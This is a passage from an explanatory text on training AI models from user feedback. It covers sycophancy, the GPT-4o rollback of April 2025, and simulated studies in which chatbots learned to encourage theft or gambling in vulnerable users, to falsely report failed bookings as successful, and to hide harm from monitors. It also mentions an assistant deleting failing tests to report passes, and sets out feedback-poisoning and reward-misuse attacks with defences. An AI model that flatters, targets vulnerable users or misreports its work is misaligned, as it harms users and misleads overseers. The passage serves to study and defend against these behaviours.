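Much of this preference is harmless, because users are often right. The worrying cases are moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, such as a bad excuse for treating a friend badly. On these, Chatbot Arena voters favoured validation by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment participants leaned the other way by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the second group may have seen their task as judging values, whereas the Arena voters picked what they personally liked. Someone who taps a thumbs up in a chatbot is probably more like an Arena voter.

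Sycophancy has sources other than user approval, and they may matter more. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each training stage. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models learned from prepared datasets, not live user ratings, so the result doesn't tell us what a live signal would do. But it suggests that a developer who adds such a signal is usually adding it to a model that already flatters people.

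People who don't want flattery can also approve of harmful advice if they rate it too soon. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a shopping chatbot on simulated ratings given straight after each conversation. They tested it on real people, who had to find a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot 3.74 out of 5 on average right after deciding. The average fell to 2.65 when buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the item, was 64%.

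Some users never find out that a chatbot has misled them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in *Who's in Charge?*. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average where a user had visibly acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it, for example by sending a message it had drafted. But the share of thumbs up was still above average where users had visibly adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. The study can't show how the same people would have rated a better reply, since each conversation happened only once.

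Users also approve of work they can't see properly, as did the people who judged the robotic hand from flat images. If a coding assistant deletes a failing test and reports that all tests pass, the programmer's thanks reward it for deleting tests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week in spring 2025. The company had already released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the default model, in about a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the update that went wrong.

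The update combined several changes, meant among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which OpenAI considered often useful because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that in combination they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it had likely amplified the shift. Users' stored memories also made the effect worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that this happened broadly.

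The updated model generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions. It also passed the safety tests that could block a release, but these dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. The only warning came from the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy.

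OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few people's unease, and it released the model because the users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in their New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add that users in the trial were more likely to return to this version daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the model validated users in over-the-top language and was too eager to keep conversations going.

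The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users complained right away, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

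So live users exposed the fault within days, as Cursor's engineers would expect, but only after the trial's approval figures had helped get the model released. Like Cursor's A/B tests, the trial mostly measured what training had already rewarded. Someone may also enjoy one compliment but tire of repeated ones. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

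OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and check more carefully whether models follow its published principles. It said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. For some releases, it planned an extra trial with volunteers who would give direct feedback.

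The thumbs signal's share of the damage is still uncertain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found the cause was too much weight on exchanges users had liked. OpenAI's published accounts are more tentative, and they include no experiment that removes one change at a time. General sycophancy from earlier training can't explain the episode by itself, since the previous version had also gone through that training and was noticeably less sycophantic.

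According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was also too flattering, but OpenAI kept it, partly because reverting to an older one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, which replaced it as the default in August 2025, validated users less, and some complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. So a company can know that approval is a flawed measure and still be under pressure to raise it.

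### When approval outweighs accuracy

OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights, but a small invented example shows how several harmless changes can combine into a harmful one. A user asks whether to put their savings into a weak business idea. On the primary reward, which measures things like accuracy and helpfulness, a candid answer scores 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. On predicted approval, the candid answer scores 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the primary reward has weight $w_p$ and approval has weight $w_a$, the flattering answer earns more when

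$$0.5\,w_p + 0.9\,w_a > 0.8\,w_p + 0.4\,w_a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{w_a}{w_p} > \frac{0.8 - 0.5}{0.9 - 0.4} = 0.6$$

Suppose one team adds approval with a weight of 0.4, and another cuts the primary weight from 1 to 0.6 to make room for other signals.

| Version | Primary weight | Approval weight | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
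| Approval added | 1 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Primary weight cut | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Both changes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Each team can test its own change and find that candour still wins. The combination takes the ratio to 0.67, and flattery wins.

A KL penalty makes this shift gradual. If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, the primary weight is 1 and β is 0.05, then the best policy flatters 27% of the time at an approval weight of 0.5 and 73% of the time at 0.7. A small increase in the approval weight near the threshold can therefore make flattery the more common answer.

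The threshold also differs from question to question. If the flattering answer leaves out just one risk, it might score 0.75 on the primary reward and win once approval has more than a tenth of the primary weight. If the primary reward gives both answers the same score, any weight on approval is enough. That last case is realistic. Sharma and colleagues generated replies to 360 prompts designed to draw out answers that take over a user's judgement, and selected the replies that a preference model scored highest. This model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, yet selecting by its scores barely changed the share of harmful replies. On such questions, a reward of this kind would do little to counteract an approval signal.

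Refusals are another difficulty because people rarely reward them. Han and colleagues found that their predictor of hearts sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Filtering out the training examples responsible helped only slightly, so they relied on a separate safety reward to compensate. Predicted hearts were negatively correlated with safety but mostly positively correlated with helpfulness.

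### Training on simulated thumbs

Six months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of repeatedly training a model on user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The best sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs down. Before the next round, the researchers trained the first model on these conversations using KTO, a method that needs only good and bad examples, not comparisons.

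The simulated users came from four settings, with about 128,000 different openings in total.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as gambling or theft | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking help | News of a successful booking, although the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
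| Advice on actions | Good experiences after a harmful choice, such as trying smoking | To omit the drawbacks, so that more users made the choice |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever, described it as a temporary loan and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after this training.

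Some users would probably not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population. Most simulated users gave sensible feedback, but a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot could read stored notes on each user, which described the minority as gullible or dependent on it. Even when the minority made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and to behave properly with everyone else.

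Training produces this kind of targeting without anyone intending it. Suppose candid advice scores 0.8 with most users and 0.3 with the vulnerable 2%, while encouragement scores 0.1 with most users and 0.9 with the vulnerable. Giving everyone candid advice averages 0.79, and encouraging everyone averages about 0.12. The highest possible average, 0.802, comes from encouraging the vulnerable users and giving everyone else candid advice. The gain over giving everyone candid advice is tiny, but a policy that can tell the groups apart gets it without lowering its score with other users.

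The chatbot easily learned to tell vulnerable users from others. In one variation, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned that users who liked red would reward harmful encouragement. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could only distinguish them through the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. Removing words like "gullible" from a memory file therefore gives little protection.

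When the researchers asked the chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A monitor that searched this reasoning for malicious intentions would have found very few, though written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

Williams and colleagues then tried two standard remedies. Mixing in safety training data did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even at up to 75% of the data, although the model's scores on public benchmarks for safety improved. Filtering often helped more. They used another language model to remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, so that training couldn't reward them. In the therapy and political settings, this removed much of the obvious harm from the training data, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the remaining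 borderline cases. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it then learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Customers would eventually discover a false booking, but they might never suspect that the chatbot had steered them away from making one.

### The objection that the users were simulated

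The obvious weakness of this work is that none of the feedback came from real people. The researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, and they concede that the setting for advice on actions was unrealistic, because harmful choices led to good experiences. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how common it is. If even a small minority of real users reward harmful replies, the 2% result suggests that a model may learn to identify those users during training. Repeatedly deploying a worsening chatbot to collect real ratings would have been expensive and hard to justify ethically. The researchers instead point to a study from the same period by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators. Paid evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, because the model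 usually has no information about the particular person who will rate it.

This reply counters the claim that nothing similar could happen in practice, but it doesn't establish how much feedback the targeting needs. Every conversation in the simulation received a rating, whereas users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. At that rate, a million replies would receive 1,000 hearts, and if 2% of them came from vulnerable users, only 20 would reinforce the harmful behavior. That may be too few for a policy to learn from. However, vulnerable people may give hearts more often than others. When Han and colleagues trained on hearts, the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where dependence on a chatbot seems most likely.

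No one seems to have directly replicated the result with real users, but later work supports parts of the argument. Sharma and colleagues' ratings come from real people, some of whom approved of harmful conversations. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Because these audiences were also simulated, the study extends the result to new tasks but doesn't answer the main objection.

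An agent might also change what people approve of. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023), a simulated recommender of political content learned to polarise its users early on, because polarised users responded more reliably to its later recommendations. This requires an algorithm that plans for rewards several steps ahead. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than conversations of one or two steps. Better methods for training on long conversations might remove that obstacle.

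### Harm that averages hide

A test that reports one number for all users can easily miss targeted harm. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies in 80% of its conversations with a vulnerable 2% of users and in none of the others. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.02 = 1.6%. The chance that a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations sees no harmful reply is

$$(1 - 0.016)^{50} \approx 0.45$$

The reviewer would have to read 186 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and might then dismiss it as an outlier. In a service with 500 million weekly users, the 2% would be ten million people.

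Approval figures make this worse because they rise when these users are harmed. If approval among the vulnerable group rises from 20% to 90% and nobody else's changes, average approval goes up by 1.4 points, and an A/B test would show the harm as a small improvement. As with other rare behaviour, a cap on the KL divergence gives little protection.

Public benchmarks can miss the problem too. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on their trained models. Most scores barely changed, and the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model. The benchmark questions didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

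If developers know which group is at risk, they can detect the harm with little testing. In the example, three test conversations with members of the group would reveal at least one harmful reply more than 99% of the time. The favourite-colour experiment shows why developers can't rely on knowing the group in advance. But they can send the same message many times with different stored profiles and look for large differences in the replies. They can also read the conversations that received the most approval, since any behaviour that training is about to reinforce will be concentrated there.

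A user's profile can affect how much a chatbot agrees with them, even without training on approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Testers who use only blank accounts will therefore underestimate how much a chatbot agrees with users whose profiles it has.

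### What to do with approval

The most direct way to avoid hasty ratings is to collect them later, but waiting for real outcomes is slow. Liang and colleagues instead had a language model simulate what would happen after the user's decision, and showed raters that outcome before they gave a rating. The simulator isn't given the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by lying about the product. In a test with 200 people, immediate ratings barely distinguished the chatbot trained this way from the ordinary one (3.69 against 3.74). After participants learned the outcome, the chatbot trained this way was rated 3.71 and the ordinary one 2.65, with regret rates of 23% and 64%.

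Delaying feedback helps only if the user learns the truth in the meantime. Shopping suits this method unusually well, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and the buyer soon finds out. But a user who has come to believe a conspiracy theory may be just as satisfied a month later.

OpenAI's first statement promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight, which sounds similar but could mean something different. Measuring satisfaction by whether people come back would have favoured the faulty GPT-4o update, since users in the trial returned to it more often. Han and colleagues chose hearts as their signal partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be active a week or two later. Rewarding return visits also gives the agent an incentive to change its users over time, as the simulated recommender did. Return visits are better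 used to identify people who depend too heavily on the product than as a reward.

When there is a record of the outcome, the developer should use it instead of the user's opinion. A booking system's log shows whether a booking went through, so a false report of success can get a negative reward even if the customer was grateful. Deleted tests and returned purchases also leave records that the developer can use this way. But no such record exists for much of what people ask chatbots about, such as whether to leave a partner.

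For those conversations, developers often use another language model as judge, and its instructions need careful wording. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised these values than when they played them down. The team had chosen values that seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Developers who tell a judge to reward support should therefore also tell it that correcting someone can be supportive.

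Limiting the weight of approval is simple, and Han and colleagues' smaller weight reduced helpfulness less than their larger one. But no single weight is safe for every question, because the threshold falls to zero wherever the primary reward can't separate candour from flattery. A minimum standard is more reliable than a low weight. Requiring a reply to score at least 0.7 on the primary reward before approval counts would rule out the flattering business advice that scored 0.5, though not the slightly flattering answer that scored 0.75. Han and colleagues suggest a similar rule for the needless goodbyes, with helpfulness as the condition, but they didn't test it.

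*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes constraining sycophancy directly. It derives the policy that stays closest to the ordinary result of training while being no more sycophantic than the base model. This would guard against an update like the one in April 2025, but it depends on a good measure of sycophancy and leaves in place any sycophancy the model had already learned. That could be most of the model's sycophancy, given how sycophantic Yang and colleagues found models to be before preference training.

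For a chatbot that people consult about their health, money or relationships, the safest use of approval is to help engineers decide what to investigate. They can look for a fault after a thumbs down, and if thumbs up suddenly increase, they can find out what people have started to like. If the company also wants to train on approval, it can restrict the signal to matters of taste, such as length and layout, and choose only among replies that have already passed an independent check. The model will then learn more slowly what pleases people, and some users will prefer a competitor's chatbot that tells them they are right.

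## Handling mistaken and hostile teachers

A developer who trains only on matters of taste still has to decide what each reaction means and whom to believe. Some well-meaning people give feedback that the learning algorithm misinterprets, and a few people deliberately give false feedback. The two problems are connected because filters that remove hostile feedback also remove some honest feedback that looks unusual.

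### Praise that depends on earlier behaviour

Many algorithms assume that a person's feedback on an action doesn't depend on what the agent did before. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption by asking people online to train a virtual dog, which had to cross a grid without stepping on certain cells. In the first two rounds, some participants saw a bad dog that walked straight through the forbidden cells, others a mediocre dog that took a needless detour around them, and others a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50, labeled from a mild electric shock to treats. The first step of the detour received an average rating of +9.8 from people who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen the mediocre dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one.

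So people seem to judge an action partly by whether it improves on what they are used to. Reinforcement learning has a similar quantity, the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy π, and V is the total it can expect if it follows π from s onward. Suppose walking through the forbidden cells is worth 1, the detour 2 and the shortest route 3. The detour then has an advantage of +1 for a dog that always walks through the cells and −1 for a dog that always takes the shortest route. People's feedback didn't match these values exactly. A dog that always takes the detour should get 0 for doing so again, but participants punished it, perhaps because they had expected it to improve by then.

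COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, changes the policy's parameters by α f ∇ln π(s, a), where f is the feedback and α is the step size. Praise always makes an action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. The older TAMER framework instead learns to predict the feedback, so praise can make an action less likely. In one test, a trainer taught a robot to stay still near a ball by giving it many quick rewards. When the trainer later gave it a single reward for staying still, the robot drove off, because one reward was less than it had learned to predict.

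A co-author trained the robot in COACH's demonstration, so we don't know how well an ordinary owner would have done. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave suboptimally under three types of feedback, including feedback that follows the advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges under all three.

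Live products probably have the same problem. Someone used to a weak coding assistant may thank it for an edit that would annoy a user of a better one. If the developer pools feedback from several versions, the labels can contradict each other even though everyone was honest. Recording which version each person was using and for how long helps. Showing two answers side by side helps more, since the person judges both against the same expectations. People can still slip or lose interest, and B-Pref, a benchmark covered in the next section, simulates these errors.

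### Rewards meant as messages

A teacher can use rewards as incentives, so that a learner who wants as much reward as possible ends up doing the task, or as messages meaning "that was right", which the learner has to interpret. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), found that people strongly tend to use rewards as messages.

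A teacher's messages can accidentally reward a learner for going in circles. Suppose a dog has ten steps to walk a four-step path to its house, and its owner gives it one point for each step forward and nothing for each step back. Walking straight home earns 4 points. If the dog stops at the door, steps back and forward three times and then goes in, it earns 7. Even if the owner takes away half a point for each backward step, the dog still earns 5.5. The detour stops earning extra points only when the penalty for a step back is as large as the reward for a step forward.

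In the first experiment, 39 people rated single moves by 24 virtual dogs on a small grid. Feedback from 36 of them contained at least one loop that a reward-maximising dog would keep walking round to collect more reward. The researchers checked this partly against the participants' own views of which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would find worthwhile. In a later experiment, the dog improved over several days and then performed perfectly for seven. People gradually reduced their rewards for the intermediate steps but never stopped giving them. By the end, the total reward for one six-step loop was no longer clearly positive.

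The most informative experiment had 180 people each train one of six learning algorithms. Four maximised reward, and two treated rewards as evidence about what the teacher wanted. People taught all six to stay on the path, but only the last two to go into the house consistently. Simulated teachers succeeded with all six when they gave a large reward for arriving and punished wrong moves, so the task wasn't too hard for the other four. Human teachers didn't cut their rewards when a learner exploited them, and they gave slightly larger rewards to the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting them.

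To interpret rewards as messages, a learner must know what people mean by them, and this varies from person to person. In the first experiment, 15 participants rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. A learner that assumes everyone teaches like the first group will misread the second group's rewards.

A coding assistant could learn a cycle of leaving small faults in its code and fixing them on request. If users thank it for each bug it fixes, and training adds up the thanks over a whole conversation, this cycle scores higher than writing correct code the first time. The developer can avoid this by scoring the finished task once, or by subtracting the points for any progress the assistant later undoes.

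### What a hostile teacher can do

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Some of those posts only repeated what users had told it to repeat, so Tay is better evidence that some users will be hostile than of how much they can teach a chatbot. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, note that Tay's users behaved differently from those of Xiaoice, Microsoft's chatbot in China. A developer therefore can't assume that a trial with little abuse in one country means there will be little in another.

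Users of a modern chatbot can't write its training examples directly, but they can send prompts and vote on the replies. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in simulation that this can be enough to change a model for everyone who uses it. They trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 examples of feedback, 200 of them hostile. In multiple-choice tests, the share of answers that endorsed a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to 65%. In a separate test with false financial news, the share rose from 34% to about 81%. A model trained to use an insecure coding practice used it in 60% of its solutions. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed these effects.

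The attack was much weaker in other conditions. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animals, the model usually answered from its earlier training. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were hostile, only 16% of its answers were false. The effect was also small under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The researchers suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has, such as writing careless code, than to teach it a new claim. They didn't test a commercial service, which may have its own filters.

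A large user base offers little protection if an attacker needs a fixed number of labels rather than a fixed share of them. In the financial news test, Hillel and colleagues found that the number mattered most. The attack still succeeded 73% of the time when ordinary examples outnumbered hostile ones by 100 to 1. But *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites an earlier theoretical result that an attacker who adds false comparisons needs a number proportional to the size of the dataset.

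Their own result suggests how both could be true. They study an attacker who reverses existing labels in a simplified version of DPO, and show that the number of reversed labels, |F|, must satisfy

$$|F| \ge \frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}$$

Here g† measures how strongly the honest data pull the model away from the policy the attacker wants, and β is a training setting that limits how far one label can pull. With g† = 40 and β = 0.1, the attacker has to reverse at least 200 labels. If the developer collects twice as much honest feedback on the disputed question, the pull roughly doubles, and so does the minimum number of reversed labels. Ten thousand extra ratings on an unrelated subject, such as poetry, would hardly change that minimum. Hillel and colleagues suspect that their ordinary examples didn't counteract the hostile ones because they were mostly about other subjects.

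If this is right, honest feedback on a topic best protects that topic, and rarely discussed topics are the most vulnerable. Learners that need few labels may also be more vulnerable, since each label affects them more.

### When reward poisoning is cheap

In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) ask more generally in which environments an attacker can make an agent adopt a chosen policy by changing its rewards only a little. They count the change as small if its total amount grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average change per episode shrinks towards zero.

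In this model, the attacker needs false rewards that make the attacker's chosen action look better than every alternative, by some fixed margin, in each state that the chosen policy visits. They must also leave the rewards for the chosen actions unchanged. If such rewards exist, the attacker has to tamper only when the agent does something else, which a competent learner does less and less often as the attack succeeds. If they don't exist, the total amount of tampering needed against some standard learners grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

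Suppose a robot earns one point for each cup it carries to the kitchen, and an attacker wants it to carry one cup at a time instead of two. If the robot learns a separate value for each kind of trip, the attacker can punish two-cup trips until the robot stops making them, and then do almost nothing more. If the robot has instead learned that reward is proportional to the number of cups, punishing two-cup trips lowers the estimated value of a cup, which makes one-cup trips look worse too. The attacker would have to keep falsifying rewards indefinitely.

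The proof covers environments in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. A large neural network meets this condition only approximately, if at all, although the predictions held in tests on learned approximations of standard benchmarks. The theory also assumes an attacker who can see and alter every reward, which an ordinary user can't do. Still, the result suggests that a drop in suspicious feedback may mean the attack has worked.

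### Identity, rate limits and caps

The simplest defence is to make accounts harder to get and limit how quickly each can give feedback. Hillel and colleagues used 200 hostile examples in their main test. If each account could supply only three, an attacker would need 67 accounts. Requiring a phone number or a paid subscription makes each account more expensive, though someone who stands to profit from false financial news may be willing to pay.

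Strict identity checks exclude people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone asking about an abusive partner. Rate limits based on internet addresses also restrict everyone who shares a library's connection. The developer can still let these people use the product and report problems without automatically training on their votes.

The next step is to cap how many labels each account can contribute. Suppose a developer has 300 labels, of which one hostile account supplied 60, or 20%, and 80 other people supplied three each. With a cap of three labels per account, the hostile account supplies 3 of the remaining 243, or about 1.2%. But if the attacker sets up twenty accounts with three labels each, they again supply 60 of 300, or 20%.

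| Situation | Hostile labels | All labels | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hostile account, no cap | 60 | 300 | 20% |
| One hostile account, cap of three | 3 | 243 | 1.2% |
| Twenty hostile accounts, cap of three | 60 | 300 | 20% |

So a cap works only as well as the identity check behind it. A cap calculated over all topics together can also hide how much influence an account has on one topic. Suppose only ten of the 80 honest users rated answers about a particular medicine, and all 30 of their labels were about it. An attacker with one capped account would then supply 3 of the 33 labels on that topic, or 9%, and an attacker with twenty would supply 60 of 90, or two thirds. The developer should calculate each account's share separately for each topic, and wait to train on a topic until enough independent people have rated it.

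Identity is easier to check with home robots because the manufacturer knows where it delivered each one. Under the hypothetical plan for the Tern, no home may supply more than 0.1% of the pooled data, so twenty homes working together could supply at most 2%.

A cap on reports per user hurts people who have an unusual need and a lot to report. Suppose four of the 80 honest users are blind, and each reports 15 places where the product doesn't work with a screen reader. A cap of three discards 48 of their 60 reports, because the system can't tell these users from an attacker by counting reports. It is better to cap only what goes into training automatically and send the rest to an engineer, who can fix a broken button without training anything.

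### Trust weights

A developer can give more weight to people whose earlier feedback looks reliable. Ju and colleagues, then at Meta, tested this on a classifier that learned from users' labels whether chat messages were safe. Their filters used a model trained on part of the data to predict the labels in the rest, then compared the predictions with the actual labels to find users or individual labels that disagreed. The table shows the classifier's error rate when all users were honest, when half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, and when half were trolls who sent only subtly unsafe messages and marked them safe.

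| Filter | All honest | Half give wrong labels | Half mark subtle unsafe messages safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The user-level approach, which considers a person's whole record as well as the single label, worked best against ordinary trolls. But all the filters in the table made results worse against subtle trolls, possibly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of their messages. The experiments used only about 200 messages and a model that is tiny by today's standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The user-level approach also did better at finding low-quality messages in real conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's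 public chatbot.

The combined score can put honest minorities at a disadvantage. It is α f + (1 − α) g, where f is the probability the model gives to the label the person chose, and g is the average of f over that person's other labels. Suppose α is 0.5 and the developer rejects labels that score below 0.5. Someone who uses a dialect the model understands poorly might have g = 0.4, so a reasonable label with f = 0.5 scores 0.45 and is rejected. An attacker who has built up a g of 0.9 can get a label with f = 0.15 accepted, because it scores 0.525.

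Trust in a teacher should therefore depend on the topic, and not only on agreement with the current model. Otherwise, the people best placed to correct the model's mistakes have the least influence. A small panel of paid reviewers who know the dialect can check a sample of the disputed labels.

### Checking what the feedback rewards

Content checks are based on what the feedback would teach, regardless of who gave it. A developer can discard votes on behaviours that feedback is not allowed to change, and can also test teachers with examples whose quality is already known.

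Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, apply this idea to services that let customers train a model with their own reward function, a program that scores the model's responses. A customer can misuse such a service by rewarding harmful answers. The researchers did this on Tinker, a commercial service, for as little as $20. A judge model's harmfulness score for GPT-OSS-20B on the HarmBench test rose from 0.25 to 79.2.

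Their defence, also named Bait, has the provider secretly replace some of the model's responses with plainly harmful ones. By default, it replaces 6 out of 24. The customer's reward function scores all 24, and the provider calculates

$$\delta = \text{average reward of the bait} - \text{average reward of the other responses}$$

If the bait responses average 8 and the rest average 1, then δ = 7, and the reward function evidently rewards harm. Whenever δ is zero or more, the provider reverses the sign of the rewards for that group, so training pushes the model away from what the customer rewarded. The provider never trains the model on the bait responses.

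In the main test, a fifth of the tasks were harmful. The harmfulness score after training was 28.6 without Bait and 6.8 with it, about the same as before training. The model still learned its legitimate task. Bait missed fewer than 10% of the harmful groups, or about 30% when the attacker knew about the defence and gave low scores to likely bait. This tactic didn't help the attacker much, because it also penalised some of the harmful answers the attacker wanted the model to learn. Protection was less complete on a simulated shopping task, where the score was 22.0 with Bait and 61.1 without it. Huang and colleagues ran these tests on their own system, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, because Tinker doesn't let customers make the changes to training that Bait needs.

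Early in training, Bait wrongly flagged as many as 75% of the legitimate groups. The model was failing nearly every task, so all the responses earned zero and δ was zero. These false flags did little damage, because reversing equal rewards changes nothing. A legitimate customer with an unusual purpose could have a more lasting problem. For example, if a security company trains a model to find weaknesses in its own software, its reward function may well give the bait a higher reward.

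A chatbot company can test its users by occasionally showing them two harmless answers, one with an obvious arithmetic error, and checking which they prefer. It can't show them dangerous answers to see who approves. The arithmetic test catches people who vote at random, but not an attacker who votes honestly except on the behaviour they want to change. Test questions also need answers that all honest people agree on. Asking which reply is more polite, for example, would penalise people from places with different manners.

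### Quarantine

The last defence is to hold new feedback before training on it. The developer can then look for patterns that no single label reveals, such as sixty votes in one night on a topic that usually gets ten a week. The developer can also train one trial copy of the model with the suspicious batch and another without it, then compare their answers on that topic. This comparison is more informative than a general benchmark, because the attacks in *LLM Hypnosis* hardly changed benchmark scores.

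Quarantine also makes the data older, which is a problem for methods that need on-policy data. A developer can avoid this by delaying only the feedback that looks unusual, but the delay then falls mostly on minorities. A sudden burst of votes, for example, may come from a coordinated attack or from patients who have just learned that a medicine has been recalled.

Someone therefore has to review the quarantined feedback by a fixed date and record a reason for anything they reject. The developer should also compare rejection rates between groups, using information that people have agreed to share. If the filters reject 30% of feedback from screen reader users and 5% of everyone else's, and reviewers find that most of the rejected feedback was accurate, the filters are misclassifying unfamiliar needs as hostility.

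## What sample-efficiency benchmarks say about safety

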